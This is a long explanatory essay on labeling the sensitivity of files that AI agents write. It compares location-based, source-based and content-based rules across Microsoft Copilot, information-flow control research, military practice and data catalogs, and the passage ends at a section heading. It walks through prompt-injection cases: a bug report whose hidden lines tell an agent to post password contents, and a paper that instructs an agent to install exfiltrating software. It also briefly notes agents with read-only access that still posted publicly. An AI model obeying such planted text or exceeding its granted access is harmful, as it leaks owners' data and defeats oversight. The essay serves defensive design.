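# Should data sensitivity labels depend on provenance in agentic workflows?

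## What a sensitivity label does when an agent writes a file

A sensitivity label is a tag, such as public, private or highly confidential, that software uses to decide where a piece of data may go. Companies label documents and emails so that, for example, a mail server can stop a confidential contract from reaching an outside address. The practice developed around documents written by people, who usually had some idea of how sensitive the text was.

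AI agents now write many such documents. An agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools such as web search, file access and email. Anything it produces and stores is an artifact, whether that is a memo, a table, a code file, a summary or an entry in the agent's own memory. The agent reads and writes in a workspace, such as a folder, a code repository or a company account, which usually holds private data too. Somebody has to decide how to label an artifact that no person wrote. A file that the agent built only from public sources is hard to label, because it sits among the company's private papers and some private information may have been in the model's input when it wrote the file. Calling the file public because its sources are public would be labeling it by its provenance, which is the record of the sources and steps it came from. Data engineers call this record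 lineage.

### From source to sink

Copilot Cowork is a Microsoft agent that works across a company's email, calendar, chat and file storage. Microsoft's *Application card* for the product lists "researching a topic, creating a document, and emailing it to stakeholders" in a single conversation as one of its intended uses.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that such a product runs. The application passes the conversation so far to the model, which either answers in plain text or requests a tool call, naming the tool and its arguments. If the model requests a call, the application runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation and passes everything back to the model. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. The context is what the model receives at each step (the request, earlier messages and tool results).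 A page that the agent read near the start is normally still in the context when it writes a file near the end, so any part of that page could end up in the file. The model can only request a tool call, and the application can refuse it, so the natural place to check a label is before the application runs the tool.

The check matters most at a sink, a tool or channel through which data leaves, such as email. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) also counts following a link, which can send data out in the web address itself. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes a command-line shell for agents that checks every network request, including those that only fetch a page, because the server can keep whatever the address contained. The paper cites an incident in which OpenAI agents with read-only access to the web still managed to post on a public wiki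 and exchange messages with other agents.

A file can be sent days or months after it is written. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that files, tickets and spreadsheets can outlive the run that produced them, and that later agents or people may treat them as settled evidence. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) lists generated artifacts among the data its agents can draw on, along with attached files and connected apps. A label held only in the first session's memory would be gone by the time the file was sent, so the label has to stay with the file.

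Microsoft's *Learn about sensitivity labels* compares a sensitivity label in office software to a stamp. The software stores the label as readable text in the file's metadata, and it stays there wherever someone saves the file. Each company defines and ranks its own levels. Microsoft's example has five, from Personal and Public up to Highly Confidential. A file can have only one of the company's labels at a time.

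The shell that Kim and colleagues built applies the same idea to files that an agent writes by running commands. While a command runs, the shell records which files it opens and which servers it contacts, and holds file changes in a temporary layer. When the command finishes, the shell compares the combined label of all the command's inputs with the policy for each file it changed. If the policy allows the changes, the shell applies them and stores the label with the files, and a later session that opens one of those files inherits the restriction. The shell checks network requests before sending them, because data can't be recalled once a server has received it.

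Ordinary offices also check labels at many points. Companies can write Microsoft data loss prevention rules that depend on a label for email, shared file stores, employees' devices, the Copilot assistant and web traffic, among other places. One of Microsoft's sample rules blocks any email labeled "highly confidential" unless the recipient's address belongs to the company's own domain, and no employee can override the block. Other systems rely on human approval before data is sent or written elsewhere. Cowork shows the user a preview and waits for approval before it sends an email, and OpenAI's workspace agents by default need human approval for actions that write to other systems.

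Even a correct label doesn't help when the check that enforces it fails. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026) reported that in January 2026 Microsoft found a bug that let Copilot Chat summarize emails correctly labeled confidential, even though data loss prevention rules were in place.

### Who may read, and what may steer

So far "label" has meant a confidentiality label, which records who may read the data. Work on agents also uses integrity labels, which record whether the data comes from a trusted source and therefore whether it may influence the agent's actions. *SPA* (2026), a paper on agents that keep data between requests, traces the two kinds of label to classic computer security models, Bell–LaPadula for confidentiality and Biba for integrity.

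Confidentiality and trustworthiness are independent, but they are easy to confuse because "safe" can mean either. In the standard example from Costa and colleagues, a search of a corporate database returns confidential, trusted information, while a search of the public web returns public, untrusted information. The web is open, so anyone may read a page and anyone may have written it. The other two combinations also exist. A customer's email to the company is private and untrusted, while the company's own published price sheet is public and trusted.

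Someone has to assign these starting labels, and reasonable people assign them differently. Microsoft's engineering post *Information-flow control* describes a connector to the code-hosting site GitHub that marks everything from a private repository as private and trusted. The sample code in Microsoft's documentation for FIDES, the system Costa and colleagues designed, marks every bug report as untrusted, even in private repositories, because the developers do not control who files one.

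Integrity matters because of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads to make the agent act for them. In an example from the FIDES documentation, an agent sorts bug reports for a software project. An attacker files a report that ends with instructions to open the file containing the project's passwords and post its contents as a public reply.

1. The agent reads the report. The software labels the text public and untrusted, the hidden lines included, and the context takes on that label.
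2. Suppose the hidden lines fool the model and it opens the password file. The software permits this, but the contents are private, so the context is now private as well as untrusted.
3. The model tries to post the reply. The posting tool accepts only public material, so the software refuses the call or asks a person to approve it.
4. Had the attacker asked the agent to overwrite a project file instead, the confidentiality label would not have helped. The integrity label would have: the file-writing tool refuses to run while untrusted text is in the context.

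The defense never depends on the model noticing the attack. In this approach, called information-flow control, software labels data at the source, carries the labels through each step and checks them at each sink.

Carrying labels through a step requires some way to combine them, because an agent seldom writes from one source. The usual answer is the most-restrictive rule: an output takes the strictest label found among its inputs. Microsoft's engineering post illustrates it with an inbox and no attacker at all. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered mail. One message, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales figures, and only Alex and Priya may read it. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures and has no right to see them yet; only Alex and Marco may read that one. A reply that the agent writes after reading both messages may go only to people who could read both:

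{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent therefore cannot send it to Marco unless a person approves. If labels use simple levels instead of lists of readers, combining public and private data gives a private label, and combining trusted and untrusted data gives an untrusted label.

The rule is imprecise, since the reply to Marco may contain no sales figures. Its defenders accept this because nobody can yet reliably trace which inputs shaped which words of a model's output. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) states that, whatever labels go into a model, "we can only assume the union of those labels comes out". The FIDES documentation acknowledges that the rule can be too conservative, because after one untrusted bug report enters the context, everything that follows counts as untrusted unless someone explicitly drops the report. Kim and colleagues' shell counts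 a file as an input even if a command only opened it.

Applying the rule repeatedly produces label creep, in which strict labels spread until almost everything has one. The remedy is declassification, the deliberate and authorized lowering of a confidentiality label. Labels can also be lost without authorization, which is called laundering. This can happen when an agent summarizes a private document, copies a paragraph from it or passes it through a tool the system trusts, and the result lacks the strict label or the mark that its source was untrusted.

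### The memo

Possible labeling rules can conflict on a single task. Suppose an employee asks an agent to write a memo on a competitor's prices using twelve public web pages, save it in the company workspace, and email it to an outside partner. In the request, the employee mentions the company's unannounced plan to enter this market as background.

The task can go three ways.

- **Case A.** The agent reads the twelve public pages and nothing else.
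- **Case B.** The agent also opens an internal price list, perhaps to set the competitor's prices beside the company's own.
- **Case C.** The agent reads only the twelve pages, as the employee asked, but one of them carries hidden instructions.

In all three, the request includes the unannounced plan, so the plan is in the context from the first step. Whether a labeling system treats it as sensitive depends on how the system labels the request. Costa and colleagues treat the user's opening message as trusted and public by default, though they allow other labels where those fit better. Under that default, the plan would enter the task as public information.

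The memo also goes through two checks, one when the agent saves it and one when the agent emails it to the partner, whose address is outside the company. The label the memo gets at the first check largely determines what happens at the second.

### Three rules and two errors

A rule that labels by location gives the memo the label of the place where the agent saves it. Microsoft offers this for shared document libraries as "location-based labeling", which doesn't inspect the content. A rule that labels by source gives the memo the strictest label among its sources, and Microsoft's Cowork labels new documents this way. A rule that labels by content considers only the finished memo's content. For example, office software can scan a document for sensitive information and apply a label if it finds any.

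Any of these rules can mistakenly block a harmless file or release a sensitive one. Blocking the memo by mistake would keep the partner from receiving a summary of prices that anyone could look up online, while releasing it by mistake would reveal the company's own prices or plans to the partner.

Kim and colleagues show both errors in one task, similar to the memo example. A user asks an agent to find related work on the web and compare it with the user's own project, which is described in a confidential design file. One of the papers the agent downloads contains an instruction to install a software package that sends the design file to an attacker. Under a permissive setup, with broad access to files and the network, the agent finishes the job, but the design file leaks. Under a strict setup, which blocks untrusted sites and confidential files, nothing leaks, but the agent cannot make the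 comparison.

A company can avoid releasing sensitive artifacts under a public label by labeling everything private, or avoid blocking harmless ones by labeling everything public, but neither policy prevents both errors. Wrongly blocked files are also easier to notice than leaks. An employee whose email bounces will soon complain and can ask for an exception, but a sensitive file sent out under a public label sets off no alarm because the software at the sink treats it as public.

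## The case for treating everything in the workspace as private

Under a location rule, if a company marks its whole workspace private, every artifact an agent saves there is labeled private, whatever the agent read beforehand. Some of those labels will be wrong, but the error usually results in a blocked file, which someone will notice, rather than a leak.

To apply the rule, the software only needs to know which folder a file is in. Labeling by source requires a full record of what the agent read, and that record has gaps whenever text loses its label as it is copied or summarized. An attacker may also forge the record. If it relies on the model's own description of its sources, hidden instructions on a web page could get the model to describe an internal price list as a press release. A location label avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on a record of what the agent read.

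If an agent can also save to a public folder, it can get a public label for anything, so the company has to control where its agents may write. A list of permitted folders is still much shorter to keep than a list of everything an agent has read.

### Fail-safe defaults

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protecting stored data. One was fail-safe defaults, which they credited to E. Glaser in 1965. Under this principle, a system denies access by default and states the conditions for granting it, rather than granting access by default and listing the exceptions. Levchenko, in *Principles* (2017), was still teaching computer security students from the same pages.

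Saltzer and Schroeder gave two reasons for denying access by default. First, nobody will think carefully about every object in a large system, so the objects nobody considered should be closed. Second, a mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to refuse someone who should have had access, and that person soon reports it, whereas a mistake in one that lists exclusions tends to let someone in, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Both reasons also apply to agents, which can write files faster than anyone can consider them.

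Fail-safe defaults do not settle whether labels should depend on location or source, because a source-based system can also start from private. It would lower the label only when a complete record shows that every input was public, so a file with a missing record would stay private. The disagreement is over whether a person must authorize the release or a program can do so based on a record. A forged record is more dangerous than a missing one because it would lead the program to lower the label.

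Economy of mechanism, another of the eight principles, also supports the location rule, because looking up a folder's label is about as simple as a labeling mechanism can be. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection mechanisms to be small and simple because employees don't normally try improper routes to a file, so ordinary use won't reveal that one is open. Someone has to find such errors by inspecting the design line by line, which works only if the design is small.

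### System-high computers

The US military ran many of its computers on a version of the location rule. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* (2005), an overview of multilevel security, explains that computers were expensive and few organizations could afford a separate one for each level of secrecy. Users at different levels could take turns on one machine, but security officers then had to worry about what a Top Secret session had left in memory or on the disk. Developers also tried to build machines that kept the levels apart while people with different clearances used them at the same time. These machines were expensive, and nobody could build one that they were highly confident would work reliably.

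In the simpler "system high" arrangement, everyone with access to the computer was cleared for all the data on it, although not everyone needed all of it for their work, and ordinary file permissions kept the projects apart. A strict label causes little difficulty inside such a system, because every user is cleared to read at that level, but it becomes a problem when data has to leave.

The Department of Defense's *Security Requirements for Automated Information Systems (AISS)* (1988) dealt with that difficulty by barring staff from relying on the classification a computer printed on its output unless the system met class B1, one of the ranked grades in the government's criteria for secure computers. Below that grade, staff had to protect all such output, even a canteen menu, at the highest classification the system handled until an authorized person had reviewed it.

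The Director of Central Intelligence's *Protecting Sensitive Compartmented Information Within Information Systems* (2000), a manual for computers holding intelligence material, applied similar reasoning to disks and tapes. It ranked systems by protection level from 1 to 5. On levels 1 to 3, a disk took the label of the most secret information ever processed on the system, unless a person reliably reviewed the disk's entire contents. On levels 4 and 5, the label followed what was on the disk. The manual therefore labeled disks by location because most machines could not keep material of different sensitivity apart, and it dropped that rule for machines that could. This precedent applies to agents only as long as nobody can trust the software around the model to keep public and private material apart.

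The term *system high mode* is now mostly historical. Its entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, carries a 2015 note listing the term for deletion. The idea is still in official use. The Australian Signals Directorate defines *system classification* as the highest classification of data a system may handle.

### The review before release

System-high operation would have been useless without a way to get ordinary material out. Under the intelligence manual, the person reviewing material for release had to be cleared for it and know the subject well enough to notice what did not belong. The review had to be thorough enough for that person to accept responsibility for the release. For electronic files, it also covered headers, footers, notes, hidden text and every layer of an image. Reviewers could sample large volumes and, with the accrediting official's approval, use automated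 checks.

The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, added its own requirements for disks and tapes leaving a secure area. Two qualified people had to review the contents, and a record of the release had to be kept for five years.

The glossary in the Director of Central Intelligence's *DCI Directives* includes everyone who receives a system's output within the system's boundary, unless an appropriate authority has reliably reviewed that output. An outsider who received an unreviewed printout therefore counted as one of the system's users, which affected how much protection the system needed.

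Agencies accepted this labor partly because the alternative was worse. The Department of Defense allowed physical and administrative safeguards in place of stronger computer controls where those controls would be too expensive, too slow, technically unsound or too disruptive. Agencies also accepted it because a leak could do so much damage. Cryptosmith points out that a defense organization cannot easily recover from some leaks, whereas a business can usually pay to repair the damage, and its managers are more likely to lose their jobs over a failed project than over a lost secret. An office that copies the military rule takes on the same delays to prevent what is usually a smaller harm.

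### Default labels in office software

Offices have still adopted milder forms of it. SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service for companies, lets an administrator set a default label for a document library, which works as a minimum for new files. If the default is Confidential and an employee saves a new file with the lower label General, SharePoint raises the file to Confidential. If the file already has a higher label, SharePoint leaves it unchanged.

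As an exception, Microsoft never lets the library default override a label that a person applied by hand, even a lower one. This is sensible for people but creates a risk with agents. If an agent works through an employee's account and the software records the agent's label as the employee's own, hidden instructions could lead the agent to mark a file Public, and the default would not override it.

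The library default also does not apply to files already in storage unless someone edits them. Microsoft scheduled an extension to those files for general release in July 2026, according to its product roadmap entry *Apply default SharePoint library labels to data at rest*.

Labels on containers, such as a team site or a whole workspace, control who can enter and how people may share from them. Microsoft does not apply these labels to the files inside, so a file that leaves the container doesn't carry its label. In Loop, a Microsoft app for shared notes and pages, the workspace label doesn't even protect files that users upload to the workspace, because Microsoft stores those in each user's own OneDrive folder. A company that labels by location therefore has to know where the software stores each file.

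Microsoft's *Start with default labeling* goes furthest toward treating everything as private. It advises companies to label all files "Confidential\All Employees" by default and to block outside sharing of those files. For existing files, it suggests applying the label to every Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF document on the relevant sites. Confidential is the second-highest of the four main levels Microsoft recommends, so this policy is slightly less strict than the intelligence manual's, under which unmarked disks got the highest level processed in the building. Microsoft says it recommends default labeling because it found that gradual rollouts were often slow and that few people adopted manual labeling.

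Another setting uses a scan instead of a human reviewer. When the option described in Microsoft's *Prevent guest access to files while DLP rules are applied* is on, guests cannot open a new file until data loss prevention software has scanned it and found nothing that would block sharing. Files in locations that no policy covers stay closed to guests, so nobody can avoid the scan by saving a file there. The setting doesn't apply to changes to existing files, so it would not block guests from a shared spreadsheet when an agent adds private figures to it.

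### The rule applied to the memo

Suppose the company from the memo example follows Microsoft's advice. The agent saves its memo in a library that labels everything Confidential by default, then attaches it to an email to the outside partner. The email takes on the attachment's label, and the mail system blocks it.

This happens in all three cases. In Case B, where the agent also read the internal price list, the block may well prevent a leak. In Case C, where a web page carried hidden instructions, the block stops a deceived agent from sending out company information in the memo. It doesn't stop the company's own staff from reading false prices that the attacker may have planted. Integrity labels are needed for that. In Case A, assuming the memo leaves out the company's plan, the block keeps the partner from reading a summary of twelve public web pages.

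The location rule would help in Case A if the memo repeated the unannounced plan from the employee's request. It would hold the memo back without anyone having to decide how to label the request. A system that treats requests as public, as Costa and colleagues' does by default, would let the memo through.

### Releasing a file in seconds

People who favor the location rule say that in Case A the employee can read the memo, see that it is harmless and change the label. Microsoft gives an example in which an employee named John wants to share a file outside the company, looks through it, decides that it isn't confidential, lowers the label to General and shares it. They argue that a false alarm takes only a few seconds of one person's time, which is worth it to prevent Case B.

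For a one-page memo that John wrote himself, the answer is a good one. John knows what went into the document. An employee releasing an agent's memo is in a different position, because the agent chose the sources and wrote the sentences. Suppose that in Case B the memo gives the competitor's price as $88 and adds that this is "12 percent below ours." Nothing in the memo looks like an internal price, but the partner can work it out:

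88 ÷ (1 − 0.12) = 100

A reviewer who knows the company's prices might catch this. One who doesn't would have to find out where the 12 percent came from, and a system that labels only by location doesn't record that. A record of sources isn't needed to assign the label under this rule, but the person who has to lower the label may badly want one.

The answer also assumes that the reviewer knows what is secret. A colleague who has never heard of the plan to enter the market could read a sentence hinting at it and see nothing wrong. The intelligence manual required reviewers to be cleared and knowledgeable, but an office usually leaves the decision to whoever wants to send the file, and that person has a reason to approve it.

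A reviewer who checks a spreadsheet carefully has to look at hidden columns, comments and notes, which takes more than a few seconds. The software does not require this check. By default, Microsoft asks users to justify lowering a label, and administrators can read the reasons later. But Office apps show the prompt only once per session, so an employee who has justified one change can lower the labels on other files without giving another reason.

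A reviewer also has to be available when the agent finishes, and has to keep reading attentively after many harmless files in a row. The measured harms of over-labeling and reviewer fatigue apply here. The claim that files can be released in seconds is most believable for a company whose agents produce a few short documents a day for people who know the subject.

### What leaves before there is a file

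A label that depends on where a file is saved can't protect information that leaves before the agent saves anything. When the agent searches the web to write the memo, it may include part of the employee's request in the query. The search provider would learn about the plan from a query such as "competitor prices in the market we are entering next spring", even if the memo itself never left the company. A folder setting can't retrieve a query once it has been sent, however much it reveals.

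The old system-high sites had a control for this that default library labels lack. Where computers approved for different classifications were connected, the Director of Central Intelligence required a check on all outgoing traffic, and only explicitly permitted traffic could pass. Some of these connections limited users to fixed-format queries, which left little room to include a secret, whereas an agent writes its own queries in free text.

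Email has a similar gap. Microsoft recommends General as the default label for email, to avoid getting in the way of daily work, and relies on attachments to raise the label. If an agent pasted the memo's text into the message instead of attaching the file, the text would go out under email's lower default. Unless some other check caught the contents, the partner would receive the memo in Case B as easily as in Case A.

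## How offices and data warehouses label derived documents by their sources

A colleague tracing the memo's "12 percent below ours" would want a list of its sources. Labeling by source depends on such a record, and large institutions labeled this way long before agents. US agencies label secret documents by source. Microsoft's office assistant and the software that tracks personal data through company databases also label by source.

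### Paragraph markings in US government documents

In the US government, officials with classification authority decide which facts are secret. Anyone with a clearance who later uses such a fact in a new document has to mark the document accordingly, which is called derivative classification. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, applies this duty to paraphrases and summaries as well as extracts. Nearly all classification is derivative. The Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the system, reported 46,800 original decisions and about 77.5 million derivative ones for fiscal year 2014.

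The writer marks each paragraph separately, with (TS) for Top Secret, (S) for Secret, (C) for Confidential or (U) for unclassified. The document as a whole takes the highest mark among its paragraphs. Suppose an analyst writes a three-paragraph note from a Secret report and a Confidential cable:

| New paragraph | What the analyst drew on | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Background on a port | A (U) paragraph of the report | (U) |
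| Shipping schedule | A (C) paragraph of the cable | (C) |
| Assessment of the traffic | An (S) paragraph of the report and a (C) paragraph of the cable | (S) |

The note is Secret overall, but a reader can see that the first paragraph is not. This applies the most-restrictive rule to paragraphs. The analyst can take an unclassified paragraph from a Secret report without carrying over the report's label.

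The note also has to list both sources and identify the analyst who marked it. If the report is due for declassification in 2036 and the cable in 2031, the note takes the later date. A writer who uses the note as a source has to cite it by name, so an investigator can trace the chain of sources.

This method depends on paragraph marks, so a document without them is generally unfit to be a source. If an agency gets a waiver from marking paragraphs, the oversight office's guidance requires the document to carry a notice that nobody may use it for derivative classification. The executive order also directs writers, where practicable, to put a small amount of classified material in a separate addendum so that the rest of the document can circulate.

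Some documents get labels that don't come from their sources. Writers can also mark a document from a classification guide, an official list of which facts are secret and at what level. This amounts to labeling by content. The order also allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items in some circumstances.

Paragraph marks would help with the memo in Case B, where the agent read the internal price list. The paragraph with the 12 percent comparison would be marked confidential and the others public, so the employee could delete that paragraph and send the rest. But human analysts can mark paragraphs this way because they know which paragraph of the source they used for each one they wrote. The software that runs an agent has a record only of what was in the context, unless it keeps the sources apart while the agent works.

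The government also makes a named person responsible for each set of marks. Derivative classifiers must take training at least every two years, with an emphasis on avoiding over-classification, or lose the authority to apply markings. They must respect the original classification decision even if they disagree, though they can formally challenge it.

### Inherited labels in Copilot and Cowork

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, labels whole files. In Microsoft's example, an employee asks it to draft a proposal from a financial analysis labeled Highly Confidential and a competitive brief labeled Confidential. Copilot labels the proposal Highly Confidential. The proposal would get the same label whether it used one figure from the analysis or all of them.

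Copilot Cowork follows the same rule for new content in Word, PowerPoint and Outlook. The new file also inherits the label's protection settings, such as encryption or a "Confidential" footer. When the sources have different labels, Cowork uses the one with the highest priority number, which the company's administrators assign. Microsoft says a higher number usually means more sensitive content, but this depends on how the administrators assign the numbers.

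A single ranking also works badly when two labels admit different people. Suppose only lawyers can open files labeled Legal, only accountants can open files labeled Finance, and Finance has the higher priority. A report that draws on both would inherit the Finance label, so accountants who can't open the legal source could read the report. The rule that Microsoft's engineers illustrated with Alex's inbox would instead limit the report to people who could read both sources. A company can avoid the problem by ranking a narrower label above both, but someone has to foresee the combination and arrange for that label to apply.

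Microsoft extended label inheritance in stages. Kusenberg's *Copilot Created the Document* (2026) traces it to a demonstration at the company's Ignite conference in 2023 and to the Word drafting tool, which by April 2024 gave a new draft the label of the file it referred to. Microsoft later added files that Copilot generates as finished documents, listing the change in its July 1, 2026 release notes as "Generated files inherit sensitivity labels". According to Kusenberg's account of that entry, such files did not previously inherit labels automatically, and Copilot now applies the highest label it finds in the referenced data. Collab365 Spaces' *Copilot-generated files now inherit sensitivity labels* (2026) gives the same account and advises teams to try the feature on a low-risk file before relying on it.

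Kusenberg, a German consultant, tested this with a fictional company acquisition. He discussed the deal with Copilot in a conversation that displayed the label Highly Confidential, then asked for a Word report. When he opened the report, Word showed the same label, although he had never set one. The label reflected where the material came from, whereas a reviewer judging by content could have released the report because every fact in it was made up.

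He also warns against relying on Copilot's chat message that the document kept its classification. A model generated that message, and other software can't enforce it. A mail server checks the label in the file's metadata instead. His test also didn't establish which files Copilot treats as sources. It is unclear whether "referenced data" includes a file that Copilot opened but didn't use.

### When the inherited label meets another one

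If the destination document already has a label, Microsoft keeps the higher of the existing and inherited labels, whether the existing one came from a person, an automatic rule, a company policy or the document library. So if a deceived agent marked a draft Public and then added text from a Confidential file, the inherited label would change the draft to Confidential, whereas a library default would not.

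That protection applies while Copilot creates the content. Afterward, a Cowork user can always pick another label from a menu, or remove the inherited one if the company doesn't require every file to have a label. A government writer who disagrees with a source's marking, by contrast, has to challenge it.

Microsoft also handles labeling failures differently for existing documents and new files. When Copilot adds text to an existing document and can't apply the inherited label, perhaps because the document is read-only or the company hasn't made the label available to that employee, it follows the principle of fail-safe defaults and does not add the text. When it generates a new file and can't apply a label, it relies on the user, who, according to the July release notes, is notified and is supposed to settle the classification before storing or sharing the file.

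Copilot doesn't carry some labels over to the new file. It doesn't apply a team site's label to text it takes from the site's pages, and it doesn't recognize the labels that protect Teams chats and meetings. A summary of a chat in a team labeled Confidential, for example, won't have that label. Microsoft also lists data from plugins and outside connectors as a gap, but it expects little harm from this because most such data has no sensitivity label. Its own Power BI reports are an exception.

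A derived document's label can also depend on its format and where it is stored. Copilot can turn documents into a spoken summary called Audio Overview. Windows Forum's *Copilot Audio Overview Inherits Strictest Purview Label When Saved to OneDrive* (2026) reports that a recording will take the strictest label among its sources if it is saved to OneDrive, but will remain unlabeled for now if it stays in the user's Copilot notebook.

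Agents, like files, can inherit sensitivity labels. Companies can build agents in Microsoft's Copilot Studio agent builder and give them documents to answer from. Each agent takes the highest label among its documents, so adding one Confidential file makes the agent at least Confidential.

### A memo with no labeled sources

None of the twelve web pages in Case A has a label that Copilot can read, since Copilot recognizes only the labels of the company using it. Microsoft's *Classify and protect Copilot content with sensitivity labels*, a training page that predates the July change, explains that if the content has no label, the output has none either, unless the app or an existing policy adds one. The page doesn't discuss the web, but the rule as written would cover it. The July change doesn't seem to alter this, because there is still no highest label among twelve unlabeled pages.

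So the memo comes out unlabeled, which is different from being labeled Public. A Public label records a decision that anyone may read the file, while a missing label may only mean that nobody made a decision. Cowork stores the files it creates in the user's OneDrive, and if the company labels new documents Confidential by default, the memo becomes Confidential and the mail system blocks it. The company would then be labeling by source, with a default for documents whose sources have no label to pass on.

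Without a default, the memo stays unlabeled, and a mail rule that checks for Confidential files lets it through. The partner receives the summary of public prices, as intended. But if nobody labeled the internal price list in Case B, that memo has no labeled sources either, and the same rule lets it through with the company's prices inside. The software can't distinguish the two memos by their labels.

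The employee's unannounced plan poses a similar problem. Microsoft's labels do not apply to prompts directly, so an agent could repeat the plan in the memo without using any labeled file.

Microsoft's *Define Sensitivity Label Inheritance Requirements for AI Outputs* tells companies to decide how inheritance should work for agents that use data from outside Microsoft's labeling system. A company could, for example, have its web-search tool mark pages as Public and treat any unlabeled internal file as Confidential. Case A would then produce a Public memo and Case B a Confidential one, if the software kept the two kinds of source apart and also counted the request as a source. The guidance also warns of laundering through agents by careless employees or attackers.

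### Tags in data warehouses

A data warehouse is a large database that a company uses for analysis. Analysts constantly build new tables in it from old ones. A table of customers might feed a table of regional sales, which feeds a chart for the marketing department. A data catalog is an inventory of these tables. Many catalogs also record lineage, meaning which tables each table was made from, because the database software can log which tables a query read and which one it wrote. The catalog can then copy a tag from a source table to everything made from it.

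Apache Atlas, an open-source catalog, does this with tags such as PII, for personally identifiable information. Its documentation uses the example of a file of employee records that someone loads into a table, from which the database offers one view for American employees and another for British ones. A view is a saved query that looks like a table. The tag travels in these steps:

1. An administrator puts the PII tag on the original file.
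2. Atlas follows the recorded lineage and adds the tag to the employee table and both views.
3. When an analyst later builds another table from one of the views, and the database reports the step, Atlas adds the tag to that table as well.
4. If the administrator removes the tag from the original file, Atlas removes the copies it had passed on.

When someone corrects a tag at the source in Atlas, the tags downstream change too. By contrast, Microsoft's inheritance labels a file when Copilot creates it, and a government writer marks the page, so anyone who later corrects the source label still has to find the documents made from it.

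Atlas doesn't rank its tags. A table built from one source tagged PII and another tagged FINANCE gets both tags, and a separate access-control program can apply the rules for each. Administrators can turn off propagation for a particular tag or block it at one link in the lineage. If a query removes every name and address from the employee records, an administrator might block the PII tag at that step. The block then applies to every later run of the query, which saves work but would repeat any mistake. If someone changes the query to let names through, the block could still be in place.

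Snowflake, a commercial data warehouse, gives each tag a value, as in "sensitivity = confidential". An administrator can set a tag to propagate to objects that depend on the tagged one, such as a view of a table, to new tables that receive its data through a query, or both. A table can have only one value for each tag, so a table derived from two sources may inherit conflicting values. By default, Snowflake then sets the value to CONFLICT, leaving a person to resolve it. The administrator can instead specify a fixed replacement value or have Snowflake choose according to the order of the tag's allowed values. The second option reproduces the most-restrictive rule only if the administrator has ordered the values by strictness.

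These choices affect who sees the data. Snowflake customers can tie a tag to a masking policy, which hides a column's contents from users without permission. A policy written to hide only columns marked "confidential" wouldn't hide one marked CONFLICT, so the administrator has to write the policy to hide columns with unresolved conflicts too.

Sources are easier to trace through a database than through a language model, because a query names the columns it reads. The software can often work out which of those columns contributed to each new one, but it can't determine how much sensitive information remains. A table of average salaries by country, made from tagged employee records, may inherit the PII tag even though no reader could identify anyone from it.

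Propagation also stops where the lineage record stops. If an analyst exports a table to a spreadsheet and emails it to a colleague, the warehouse may record the export but can't track the file after that. The same gap appears when an agent queries the warehouse and writes a memo, because the database records the query but not the memo. To carry the tag over to the spreadsheet or memo, the company would need software that translates a Snowflake tag value into a Microsoft label. Copilot's difficulty with labels from outside connectors suggests that companies shouldn't take that translation for granted.

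### Wrong labels at the source

All of these systems copy someone's earlier decision, even if it was wrong. If an official marks a harmless fact Secret, every writer who uses it has to repeat the mark. If nobody tags a column of phone numbers, Atlas has no tag to pass on. Inheritance can make an error do more harm, because one missing label on a widely used source can leave dozens of new files unlabeled.

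Agents also find neglected files much more easily than people do. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, describes a comedy sketch from December 2026 in which an employee asks Copilot for help with her goals for the next quarter. Copilot finds a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and suggests that she plan around losing her job in February. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, told John that his firm had seen many real cases of agents revealing material information to employees who shouldn't have had access to it.

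Copilot can do this without breaking any access rule, because it shows employees only files they already have permission to view. In many companies, employees can view far more than anyone intended because of sites open to the whole staff, public links and groups whose membership nobody has reviewed in years. Finding such a file would once have taken an employee hours, and few bothered. According to Bargury, companies built their permission systems around people, whom a little effort would deter, whereas agents can keep searching.

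Oversharing is a fault in permissions, and a label can partly make up for it. If a label had encrypted the restructuring file in the sketch so that only the personnel department could open it, Copilot would not have summarized it for Brenda. If the file had carried a Confidential label without encryption, Copilot could still have shown it to her, but any document she asked Copilot to write from it would have inherited the label. If the file had only "Don't Share" in its name, the new document would have inherited no label, and Brenda could have saved her new goals, including the layoff date, and sent them to a friend outside the company.

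Permissions can also fail in a shared channel. Microsoft's Channel Agent answers questions for a group in Teams, but it checks only whether the person asking may read a source, so its summary can include material that others in the channel can't open. The chat shows the highest label among the sources, but those readers learn that the material is sensitive only after they have seen it.

Companies can look for these files before an agent finds them. Microsoft offers a weekly assessment of oversharing risks and a report of every site that a given user or group can reach. Labeling the backlog is slower. In *Auto-Label Policy puts Sensitivity Labels on Files at Rest*, Redmond (2026) welcomes the new policy that gives a library's default label to older unlabeled files, but notes that each company can have only one such policy, limited to ten sites. A large company with thousands of sites would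 have to choose the ten that matter most.

Microsoft also plans to exclude some unlabeled files and emails from Cowork's answers. According to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026), a data loss prevention control expected in January 2027 would exclude those that Microsoft's software had already classified as sensitive. In Case B, this could keep an unlabeled price list out of the memo, but only if the software had recognized it as sensitive from its contents.

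## The case for source-based labels inside an agent

Kusenberg's test of Copilot left it unclear whether a file counts as a source if the assistant opens it but doesn't use it. The software that runs an agent can avoid this question by counting everything that enters the model's context. Because it passes the model every message and tool result, it has a complete list of what could have shaped a memo, though it can't tell which items did. Researchers have built labeling systems on that list, with rules exact enough to allow mathematical proofs of what the systems prevent.

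### Denning's lattice

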